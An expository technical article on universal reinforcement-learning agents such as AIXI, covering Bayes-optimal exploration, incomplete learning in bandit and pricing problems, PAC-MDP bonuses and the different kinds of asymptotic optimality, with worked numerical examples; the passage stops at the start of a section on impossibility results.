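# Exploration and asymptotic optimality in universal agents, and whether learning and planning can be designed separately

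## Universal agents and how AIXI is defined

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an agent that has to learn to act well in any computable environment, meaning any world whose responses a computer program could generate. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines a Bayesian predictor with a planner. The predictor weighs every computable hypothesis about the world by how well it fits the past and how short a program can express it, and the planner picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can run it, but it is useful in theory for studying how to act well in an unknown world when computing power is unlimited.

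An agent has to try an action to learn what it does, and trying one sometimes causes a loss the agent can never recover. AIXI decides whether to explore by maximising expected reward under its own prior, and in some environments it stops exploring and acts badly from then on. Researchers have since built universal agents with stronger guarantees, but those guarantees have drawbacks too. AIXI's failure also bears on whether one can build a predictor and a planner independently and then combine them, as the definition of AIXI seems to suggest.

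### Actions, percepts and histories

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), an agent takes an action $a_t$ at each time step $t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions are motor commands and network packets, the observations are camera and sensor data, and the reward might come from a human supervisor. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ contains all actions and percepts before step $t$.

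A policy $\pi$ maps each history to the next action or to a probability distribution over actions. An environment $\nu$ maps a history and an action to a probability distribution over the next percept. The agent does not know the true environment $\mu$, but it has a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidates, and the theory assumes that $\mu$ is one of them.

Most work on reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) makes stronger assumptions than this general setting does. In a Markov decision process, the standard textbook model, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Most Atari games fit this model if the last four frames of the screen are treated as a single observation. In the general setting, the next percept may depend on anything in the history. Textbook models also commonly assume that the agent can get from any state to any other,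 so it can recover from any mistake. The general setting doesn't assume this, so it allows traps, which are situations where no later action can recover the lost value.

One remaining simplification is that the agent and environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program but false for a robot whose computer is part of the environment.

### Discounting and value

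A sum of rewards over an endless future can diverge, so the theory gives each step a discount weight $\gamma_t \geq 0$ and requires that the weights have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ on. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, given a history, is the expected discounted future reward divided by that remaining weight:

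$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big].$$

The division keeps every value between 0 and 1. An agent that collects a reward of 1/2 at every step has value 1/2 both at step one and at step one million. Without the division, the gap in value between any two policies would shrink to zero because the weights do, and claims about long-run performance would be meaningless. The optimal value $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that any policy can reach from the given history. With finitely many actions and percepts and with bounded rewards, every environment has a policy that attains it.

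How far ahead does such an agent have to look? The effective horizon is the number of steps that hold all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1, the effective horizon is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$, rounded up. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 44 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 when $\gamma = 0.99$. This horizon doesn't depend on the agent's age, but with $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$ the horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is roughly $99t$, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Cutting a plan off at the effective horizon changes its value by at most $\varepsilon$.

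### The mixture and the universal prior

If the agent knew $\mu$, it would only have to plan. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, works through that case first and remarks that there is "nothing remarkable" in it, since it is ordinary sequential decision theory in a new notation. The new idea is a substitution. Wherever the equations for the optimal policy contain the unknown $\mu$, Hutter puts a mixture $\xi$ of all the candidates:

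$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

The double bar separates percepts from actions. Environments assign probabilities to percepts given the actions. The prior weight $w(\nu)$ is positive for every $\nu$ in the class.

As the history grows, Bayes' rule shifts the weights:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}.$$

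An environment's weight doubles if it assigned the latest percept twice the probability that the mixture did, and drops permanently to zero if it assigned the percept probability zero. The agent predicts the next percept by averaging the predictions of all the environments, weighted by their current weights.

AIXI needs a prior over a very large class of environments, and the usual choice is $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$ on a fixed universal Turing machine (a machine that can simulate every other Turing machine). An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the prior weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed the same kind of weighting for sequence prediction in 1964. It favours simple explanations, in line with Ockham's razor, and keeps every explanation that fits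 the data, as Epicurus advised.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give an equivalent description, in which the probability of a sequence of percepts is the probability that the universal machine prints it when given random coin flips as its program and the agent's actions as input. The weights depend on which universal machine one picks, and that choice matters a great deal for AIXI.

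The class $\mathcal{M}$ is slightly larger than the class of all computable environments. It contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, including environments where there is some probability that no further percept arrives. One can read this probability as the chance that the world ends or the agent dies, though Leike and Hutter treat it mainly as a technical device.

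AIXI is then the optimal policy in $\xi$:

$$\pi^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \in \arg\max_{a} V^*_\xi(h_{<t}a),$$

where $V^*_\xi(h_{<t}a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally in $\xi$ from then on. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, still define it this way. Two actions may tie for the maximum, in which case AIXI may take either.

### Prediction inside the plan

In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter describes AIXI as a union of decision theory, which handles active agents in known environments, and Solomonoff induction, which handles passive prediction of unknown ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents it roughly as two steps, first approximating the unknown environment by Solomonoff induction and then acting optimally on the approximation. In the formula, the predictor appears at every level of the plan,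 so the two parts are less separate than these steps suggest.

Take an agent with only two steps to live. Its optimal value in the mixture is

$$V^*_\xi = \frac{1}{\gamma_1+\gamma_2} \max_{a_1} \sum_{e_1} \xi(e_1 \mid a_1) \Big[ \gamma_1 r_1 + \gamma_2 \max_{a_2} \sum_{e_2} \xi(e_2 \mid a_1e_1a_2)\, r_2 \Big].$$

This alternation of maximising over actions and averaging over percepts is called expectimax. Both predictions in it come from the same mixture, but at different weights:

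$$\xi(e_1 \mid a_1) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e_1 \mid a_1), \qquad \xi(e_2 \mid a_1e_1a_2) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid a_1e_1)\,\nu(e_2 \mid a_1e_1a_2).$$

The inner weight $w(\nu \mid a_1e_1) = w(\nu)\,\nu(e_1 \mid a_1)/\xi(e_1 \mid a_1)$ is the posterior the agent would hold after taking $a_1$ and receiving $e_1$. Before acting, the planner works out what the agent would predict and do after each possible percept.

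For example, suppose there are two candidate environments, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, each with weight 1/2. The agent acts twice, each time choosing between a "safe" and a "risky" action, and both steps count equally. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. The risky action gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 is 0.8 in $\nu_1$ and 0.2 in $\nu_2$.

- Start with the safe action. It pays 0.5 and leaves the weights where they were, so either action has an expected reward of 0.5 at the second step. The total is 1.0.
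- Start with the risky action. Its expected reward is also 0.5. If it pays 1, the weight of $\nu_1$ rises to 0.8, and repeating the risky action has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it pays 0, the weight of $\nu_1$ falls to 0.2, the risky action is now worth only 0.32, and the agent switches to the safe 0.5. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.09.

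After dividing by the two steps, the values are 0.5 and 0.545, so the agent starts with the risky action. If the weights were fixed at 1/2 throughout the tree, the totals would tie at 1.0. The extra 0.09 in the total therefore comes entirely from updating the weights inside the plan. This is a small example of the value of information, which AIXI accounts for without a separate exploration term.

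AIXI does the same calculation over all environments in its class, out to the horizon that the discounting sets. When it reaches a history, it takes the action it had already planned for that history, because the discount weights do not change as time passes.

This agent is optimal in the exact sense that no policy has a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments by their prior weights. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that this does not mean it gets the highest reward possible in each individual environment. The *Treatise* overstates the result when it suggests that such an agent "will perform as well as possible in any environment".

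### An ideal that no computer can run

Hutter names incomputability as the model's major drawback. Leike shows that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program, even one allowed to revise its answer forever, settles on AIXI's action in every case. Policies that come within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's value are limit computable, but this gives no way of knowing when the program has made its last revision.

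Hutter's AIXI*tl* is a restricted version of AIXI that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. Its computation time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. A more practical version, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the universal mixture with an efficient context-tree predictor and samples the expectimax tree at random. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, treat AIXI as a theoretical upper bound and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern engine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "theoretical gold standard" for a single agent, but adds that it will not converge to acting optimally if its prior is badly chosen.

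### What Bayesian prediction guarantees

The predictor, taken alone, is extremely good. Suppose a program of $|p|$ bits generates an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and Solomonoff's method has to guess each next symbol. According to Leike, the total number of wrong guesses over the whole infinite sequence is at most about $1.4|p|$. A 1,000-bit program therefore costs at most some 1,400 mistakes, ever. (Certainty comes more slowly. The probability that the method gives to the correct symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.)

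The long-run guarantee rests on a theorem about the merging of opinions, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let $P$ be the true distribution over infinite sequences and $Q$ the predictor's distribution. If $Q$ gives positive probability to every event to which $P$ does, then with probability 1 under $P$, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event, given the data so far, goes to zero as the data come in. This includes events that depend on the infinite future, such as no white raven ever turning up. A Bayesian mixture meets the condition whenever the true distribution $\mu$ is in its class, because it gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it.

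Leike carries this over to agents. A policy and an environment together generate a distribution over histories, so fix any policy $\pi$ and compare what the mixture predicts under $\pi$ with what the true environment does under $\pi$. The theorem applies. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so once the two distributions are close, the two values must be close too:

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1, when } \pi \text{ generates the history.}$$

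Because of the condition at the end, the theorem guarantees only on-policy prediction, meaning that the agent comes to predict correctly the results of the actions it takes. The guarantee does not cover off-policy prediction, which concerns the results of actions the agent does not take.

An example with two levers shows why. In environment $\nu_1$, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever always gives 1. In $\nu_2$, the left lever also gives 0.5, but the right lever gives 0. Suppose $\nu_1$ is the true environment, $\nu_2$ has nine times its prior weight, and the policy always pulls left. Both environments predict every percept perfectly, so the odds stay at nine to one however long the policy runs. The mixture predicts the left lever's reward correctly from the start, but it predicts an expected reward of 0.1 for the right lever, where the true reward is 1. The policy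 has value 0.5, while the optimal value is 1. The merging theorem still holds because it concerns only futures that this policy can bring about.

This problem arises because an agent's policy determines which data it receives. A passive predictor avoids it because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. Leike notes that an agent that explored enough would take each action sometimes, which would make every action on-policy and let the agent compare them all with confidence. Nothing in AIXI's definition makes it explore that much.

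## How a Bayes-optimal agent decides whether to explore

AIXI is a Bayes-optimal agent, meaning its policy has the highest expected discounted reward under its own mixture. Such an agent explores while it expects exploring to increase this reward, and may stop for good once it no longer does. A choice between two slot machines illustrates both behaviors.

### A safe arm and an unknown arm

In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, called arms. An arm's payout depends only on the arm, so the agent can always return to one it has left.

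Suppose the safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown arm is good with probability $p$, in which case it always gives 1, and otherwise it is bad and always gives 0. Discounting is geometric with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the current step has a tenth of the remaining weight and all later steps together have nine tenths.

One pull of the unknown arm settles the matter. If it pays 1, the agent keeps pulling it and has value 1. If it pays 0, the agent gets nothing now and returns to the safe arm, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying the unknown arm is therefore worth

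$$p + (1-p) \times 0.45,$$

while staying with the safe arm is worth 0.5. Trying wins when $p$ is above 1/11, or about 0.091. Putting the test off never helps, because the value of a delayed test is a weighted average of 0.5 and the value of testing now. So the agent tries the arm at once or never.

At $p = 0.2$, trying is worth 0.56, so the agent pulls the unknown arm even though it will probably get nothing. At $p = 0.05$, trying is worth only 0.4775, so the agent takes the safe 0.5. Both hypotheses predicted that 0.5 with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves $p$ at 0.05, and the agent makes the same choice at every later step. If the unknown arm is good, the agent's value stays at 0.5 forever, while the optimal value is 1.

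Splitting the calculation into two parts shows why the agent acts differently in the two cases. For $p$ below 0.5, pulling the unknown arm gives up 0.1 × (0.5 − $p$) in expected reward at this step. The pull also has a value of information, which is the expected gain from using what it reveals in later choices. With probability $p$ the agent discovers a good arm and earns 1 instead of 0.5 at every later step, so the value of information is 0.9 × $p$ × 0.5.

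| Probability that the arm is good | Immediate cost | Value of information | Value of trying | Bayes-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0.4775 | Safe arm |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.505 | Unknown arm |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.56 | Unknown arm |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.67 | Unknown arm |

As in the earlier two-step example, ordinary planning accounts for the value of information without an added bonus. The same calculation leads the agent not to explore at $p = 0.05$.

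### Planning without future learning

A simpler way to plan is certainty equivalence, which means planning as if the current estimate were true and would never be revised. A certainty-equivalent agent pulls the unknown arm only if its estimated average reward $p$ is above 0.5. At $p = 0.2$ it stays with the safe arm forever, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent would try the unknown one.

The two kinds of planning differ by a single symbol in the equation that Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, give for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities:

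$$V_H(b,s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid b,s,a)\, V_{H-1}(b',s') \Big\}.$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $R(s,a)$ is the known reward, $H$ is the number of steps left and $b$ is the agent's belief about the transitions. The belief is a table of counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state. After a move to state $s'$, the agent adds 1 to the matching count to get the new belief $b'$. An action's value therefore depends on both the state and the belief it leads to, an idea that Kolter and Ng trace to work on dual control in the 1960s. If $b'$ were replaced by $b$, the equation would describe a certainty-equivalent planner.

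Planning over beliefs as well as states has benefits but takes much more computation, because the planner must compute a value for every combination of state and belief. Kolter and Ng note that this is usually intractable, though bandits are an exception.

According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi's *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010), companies that set prices analytically commonly plan without $b'$. They estimate a demand model, charge the best price for that estimate, and repeat the cycle when new sales data arrive. This ignores how today's price affects what the company will know tomorrow.

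### How patience lowers the threshold

For a general discount factor, the Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown arm when

$$p > \frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} > 1-\gamma.$$

A failed test loses 0.5 for one step, while a successful test gains 0.5 at every step from now on. The more the future counts, the lower the chance of success needed to justify the test. At $\gamma = 0$, where only the current step counts, the threshold is 1/2 and the agent acts exactly like the certainty-equivalent one, whose threshold is 1/2 for every $\gamma$. The Bayes-optimal agent's threshold falls to 1/3 at $\gamma = 0.5$, to 1/11 at 0.9, to 1/101 at 0.99 and to 1/1,001 at 0.999.

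An agent with $p = 0.05$ would try the arm if $\gamma$ were 0.99. But the threshold is above zero for every $\gamma$ below 1, so an agent with a small enough positive $p$ would not try it.

This depends on the horizon staying the same length. With the weights $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, under which the agent looks further ahead as it ages, an agent with $p = 0.05$ pulls the safe arm 36 times and then tries the unknown one. It has learned nothing in the meantime, but the reward it might lose by testing the unknown arm is now small enough compared with the future reward it might gain.

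### Giving up after bad luck

In the example so far, the agent that goes wrong never explores. When payoffs are noisy, an agent can also go wrong by exploring, drawing the wrong conclusion and then no longer exploring.

Suppose a good arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and a bad arm pays 1 with probability 0.2, as in the two-step example of the previous section. The agent starts at even odds, the safe arm still pays 0.5, and $\gamma$ is again 0.9. Each payoff of 1 multiplies the odds that the arm is good by four, and each payoff of 0 divides them by four, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The optimal policy is to pull the unknown arm until the zeros outnumber the ones by two, then switch permanently to the safe arm. The probability that the unknown arm is good is then 1/17, or about 6%, and one more pull would be worth about 0.476.

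If the arm is good, the chance that the zeros ever outnumber the ones by two is $(0.2/0.8)^2 = 1/16$. In those cases the agent gets 0.5 a step instead of an average of 0.8, and the error lasts because the agent stops pulling the arm and gets no more evidence about it. An agent that wrongly favours a bad arm keeps pulling it and eventually sees enough zeros to correct the error.

Economists found this effect in the 1970s. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know the demand for a product and chooses from a finite set of prices. As Harrison and colleagues recount, Rothschild showed that a seller who follows an optimal policy may never learn the demand. This is now known as incomplete learning.

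Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, found this incomplete learning in a more general bandit model and attributed it to discounting. The optimal policy in such a model computes a Gittins index for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest index. An arm's index is the sure payoff per step that would leave the agent indifferent between receiving that payoff forever and trying the arm. For the noiseless unknown arm at $p = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the index is about 0.345, while the safe arm's index is 0.5. An arm produces no data unless the agent pulls it, so the unknown arm's index stays below the safe arm's and the agent never pulls it.

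### Prices that reveal nothing

Rothschild's seller chooses from a finite menu of prices. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller who can charge any price can also fail to learn, even though such a seller could test the market with small changes.

An example from Harrison and colleagues shows the difficulty. A customer buys at price $x$ with probability either $1.4 - 0.9x$ or $0.8 - 0.3x$, and the seller does not know which formula is true. Both formulas give a probability of 0.5 at a price of 1, so a sale or refusal at that price is not evidence for either one. If the seller believes the second formula is true with probability 2/3, the average of the two formulas, weighted by this belief, is $1 - 0.5x$, and the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer is exactly 1. The seller charges 1 and learns nothing, so the belief stays the same and the seller charges 1 again.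 The best price would have been about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses about 8% of the attainable revenue if the first is true and about 6% if the second is true.

That seller considers only the next sale. McLennan's result is more surprising because its seller plans optimally over an infinite discounted future. For some linear demand curves, this seller's prices still converge to the uninformative price with positive probability. Harrison and colleagues call discounting crucial to this result. They also show that if a seller always chooses prices at which the two predicted probabilities of a sale differ by at least some fixed amount, belief in the true demand curve approaches certainty exponentially fast.

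Incomplete learning is not always harmful. *The ignorant monopolist redux* describes sellers whose pricing, designed to maximise discounted profit, converges so quickly that they learn only the most local features of demand. If the best price lies in that neighbourhood, they lose nothing by not knowing the rest of the curve. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) found in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation* that whether the decision maker attains the highest possible payoff depends heavily on local properties of the payoff function, such as smoothness.

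### The PAC criterion in Markov decision processes

The PAC-MDP standard from computer science (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") rules out settling on the wrong arm. An algorithm meets it if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible at all but a limited number of steps. The limit must be polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the horizon, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The bad steps can occur at any time. Algorithms that meet the standard typically treat any action they have rarely tried as if it were very valuable, which leads them to try it.

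Kolter and Ng compared this with Bayesian exploration using a simple algorithm. It plans with a fixed belief, as a certainty-equivalent agent does, but adds a bonus of $\beta/(1+n)$ to the reward of an action that the agent has tried $n$ times in the current state, where $n$ includes the counts built into the prior. They proved that with $\beta = 2H^2$ the bonus is large enough to cover everything the true Bayesian planner could gain by updating its beliefs. With high probability, the algorithm then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value at all but a polynomial number of steps.

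Kolter and Ng compare their algorithm with a PAC-MDP algorithm whose bonus, $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, shrinks far more slowly. For the same $\beta$, this bonus is about ten times as large as theirs after 100 tries and a hundred times as large after 10,000. They proved that if an algorithm's bonus shrinks faster than this, so that it is at most $\beta/n^q$ for some $q$ above 1/2, there is a Markov decision process in which, with probability above 0.15, the algorithm falls short of the optimum by more than a fixed amount at an unbounded number of steps.

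The proof uses a bandit with one known arm and one random arm that is slightly better on average. The chance error in an average of $n$ payoffs shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A bonus that shrinks faster than this can become too small to make up for a run of low payoffs from the random arm, and the algorithm then chooses the known arm.

The theorem formally concerns algorithms with bonuses. Kolter and Ng also argue, informally, that Bayesian exploration itself fails the PAC-MDP standard, because an agent that maximises reward over a limited horizon has no reason to run tests that cannot increase its reward within that horizon. The safe-arm example directly supports their claim. A bandit is a Markov decision process with one state, and when the unknown arm is good, the agent with $p = 0.05$ falls 0.5 short of the optimum at every step.

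### Whether stopping is a mistake

A defender of Bayes-optimality can reply that this agent acts correctly. If 20 agents with $p = 0.05$ all try the arm, and it is good for exactly one of them, that one gains 0.5 and the other 19 lose 0.05 each, for a total loss of 0.95. An agent that tests the arm anyway does worse on average, according to its own beliefs. Kolter and Ng make a similar point about the PAC-MDP algorithms, which typically need a great deal of exploration in practice.

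Genewein and colleagues restated this view in June 2026. They write that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting "implicitly", because an action that is likely to reduce the agent's uncertainty helps it get more reward later and so already counts as a high-reward action. They contrast this with bonuses that reward novelty or unpredictable observations for their own sake. If a third arm gave no reward and displayed random digits, an agent with a bonus for unpredictability might pull it forever. For the Bayes-optimal agent, the arm's value of information would be zero, since no later choice depends on the digits.

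They also say that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it has "sufficient certainty about the environment". In the safe-arm example, the agent at $p = 0.05$ doesn't explore, even though it thinks there is a 5% chance that it is giving up half of the attainable reward forever. It has no data on the arm, so its 95% certainty comes entirely from the prior. With the same 5% doubt, it would explore at $\gamma = 0.99$. "Sufficient" can therefore only mean that the agent no longer expects another test to increase its total discounted reward, and an agent can reach that point without having learned what the environment is like.

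The case for Bayes-optimality is only as good as the prior. If a factory is known to make one good machine in twenty, 0.05 is the right probability and leaving the machine alone is the right choice. AIXI's prior has no such backing, since it depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. AIXI stops exploring too early in some environments in its class, whichever universal machine one picks. Two agents that start with $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.05$ facing the same good arm end up with values of 1 and 0.5, and the second never gets evidence that would change its belief.

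## What asymptotic optimality requires

Unlike Bayes-optimality, which is defined relative to the agent's own prior, asymptotic optimality depends on how the agent performs in the true environment. The agent may start out knowing nothing, but its expected future reward must approach the most that any policy could get from the same position. This must hold in every environment of the class, including those to which the prior gives little weight.

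Write the gap at step $t$ as

$$\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}).$$

The gap always lies between 0 and 1. For the agent that starts with $p = 0.05$ and never tries a good arm, the gap is 0.5 at every step, so the agent fails every version of the test. The test has several versions because the history is usually random, and a random quantity can go to zero in more than one sense. Lattimore and Hutter defined the strong and weak versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), and Leike lists them with two others.

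| Kind of asymptotic optimality | Condition as $t \to \infty$ |
|---|---|
| Strong | $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[\Delta_t] \to 0$ |
| In probability | the probability that $\Delta_t > \varepsilon$ goes to 0, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ |
| Weak | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \Delta_k \to 0$ with probability 1 |

In each row, the policy $\pi$ produces the history, and the condition must hold for every $\mu$ in the class. The running average in the last row is a Cesàro average.

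### How the four kinds differ

Optimality in mean and optimality in probability are equivalent. If the expected gap is small, large gaps must be rare, and if large gaps are rare, they add little to the expectation because no gap exceeds 1. Leike likens this kind of optimality to the PAC standard without a bound on the time required. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the probability of falling more than $\varepsilon$ short eventually drops below $\delta$.

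Strong optimality implies all the others. Neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other, and a two-armed bandit shows this. One arm always gives reward 1, the other always gives reward 0, and discounting is geometric with $\gamma = 0.9$. The following three policies all pull the bad arm infinitely often.

| When the policy pulls the bad arm | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
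| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | No | No | Yes |
| With probability $1/t$ at each step $t$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Throughout steps $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}-1$, with probability $1/k$ for each such block | No | Yes | No |

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses the policy that errs at powers of two. The policy pulls the bad arm 20 times in the first million steps, so its regret, the total reward it gives up, grows only logarithmically. But whenever it pulls the bad arm, the current step holds a tenth of the remaining discount weight, so the gap is at least 0.1. Because the timing isn't random, the expected gap is also at least 0.1 at those steps, and only the gap averaged over time goes to zero.

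The policy that errs with probability $1/t$ pulls the bad arm about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and it never stops pulling it. It is still strongly optimal, because value is an expectation taken before the agent randomly chooses its action, so the policy's value at step $t$ is at most $1/t$ below the optimal value.

The block policy chooses an arm at the start of each block and keeps it until the block ends. Around step one million, the chance that it is in a bad block is 1 in 19. This chance keeps falling towards zero, so the expected gap does too. However, the chances $1/k$ have an infinite sum, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad blocks. At the end of each one, the agent has spent more than half of its steps so far on the bad arm, and the average gap is again about a half or more.

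Papers do not always distinguish these kinds of optimality. The main example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while and then draws again. Leike and colleagues (2016) proved that it is optimal in mean and left open whether it is weakly optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines weak optimality by the running average, as above, but calls Thompson sampling weakly optimal on the basis of the 2016 paper. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) makes the same claim on the same basis. A survey, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), defines weak optimality and then calls Thompson sampling asymptotically optimal without specifying which kind.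 The block policy shows that optimality in mean does not always imply weak optimality, so the 2016 theorem doesn't establish that Thompson sampling is weakly optimal.

Each kind also has an $\varepsilon$-version. Kim and Lee call a policy strong asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal if, with probability 1, the limit superior of the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, which means the gap eventually stays below any number larger than $\varepsilon$. This suits agents that never reduce their exploration. A policy that pulls the bad arm with probability 0.01 at every step has a constant gap of 0.01. It fails all four exact conditions, but it is $\varepsilon$-optimal in this bandit for any $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 or more.

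### Learning from someone else's history

In all of these definitions, the agent produces its own history, whereas the self-optimising property concerns histories that another policy produced. In Kim and Lee's formulation, a policy is self-optimising for a class of environments and a "historic policy" $\pi'$ if, in every environment of the class, its gap goes to zero with probability 1 when $\pi'$ has chosen all the actions so far. The policy's value at each step is what it would get from then on if it took over from $\pi'$ with that history.

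The two-lever example shows how this differs from the other definitions. A Bayes-optimal agent that starts with no history and doubts the right lever may pull the left one forever and get 0.5. If the same agent takes over from a predecessor that pulled the right lever even once and got 1, that history rules out the pessimistic hypothesis, and the agent's value is 1.

Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimising for a class and a historic policy (the policy that generated the history), then the Bayes-optimal policy is too. Leike writes that this theorem "has been a source of great confusion", because its statement in Hutter's book is not very explicit about how the histories arise. The theorem shows that a Bayes-optimal agent learns enough from the history of a policy that explores thoroughly, but not that the agent would have explored thoroughly itself.

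The theorem does cover the agent's own history when the environments are Markov decision processes with finitely many states, the agent can always return to any state, and the effective horizon grows without limit. A policy can then discard the history at any moment and explore everything from scratch. Reaching a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, which become a vanishing share of the growing horizon. Such policies do well after any history, including the Bayes-optimal agent's own, so the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly optimal in this class. Neither the argument nor the conclusion holds if the horizon is bounded.

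Lattimore and Hutter use a stricter version, which requires the gap to vanish on every infinite history, regardless of which policy chose the actions. The agent's own history is one of these, so this version implies strong optimality. The converse does not hold, even approximately. Kim and Lee prove that their agent, which is strong asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal on its own histories, is not $\varepsilon$-self-optimising for some classes and historic policies.

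### Failures that count as optimal

Suppose the first action decides everything, with "left" leading to a reward of 0 forever and "right" to a reward of 1 forever. An agent that goes left has a gap of 1 at the first step and 0 at every later step, because no policy can do better from inside the trap. The agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in this environment. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally". The optimal value at each step is calculated from the agent's actual history, so later gaps exclude earlier losses that can't be recovered. Lattimore and Hutter think this is unavoidable for agents that have to learn in environments with traps, and note that PAC guarantees for arbitrary finite Markov decision processes have the same problem.

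An agent can also miss some opportunities and still be weakly optimal. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, but playing "down" at step 2, 4, 8 or any later power of two makes the reward 1 at every later step. An informed agent plays "down" at step 2 and gets 1 forever after. An agent that always plays "up" gets 0.5 forever and is still weakly optimal in this environment. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its gap is 0.4 at each power of two, but only 0.002 when the next power of two is 50 steps away. At most steps the next chance is so distant that discounting makes it nearly worthless, so the average gap goes to zero. The agent is not optimal in mean, because the gap returns to 0.4 at every power of two.

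This also limits simple random exploration. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent exploring with probability $1/t$ may never learn about effects that appear only at exponentially rare times. If an agent plays "down" with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, there is about a 29% chance that it never plays "down" on a step that is a power of two, from step 2 onwards. An agent with the same exploration rate was strongly optimal in the two-armed bandit.

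### The locked reward

Lattimore and Hutter proved three impossibility results about the class of all deterministic computable environments. They define a policy as a function from histories to actions, so the results cover only deterministic policies, a restriction Leike stresses. Restricting the environments to deterministic ones makes the results stronger, because a policy that fails in this class also fails in any class that contains it.

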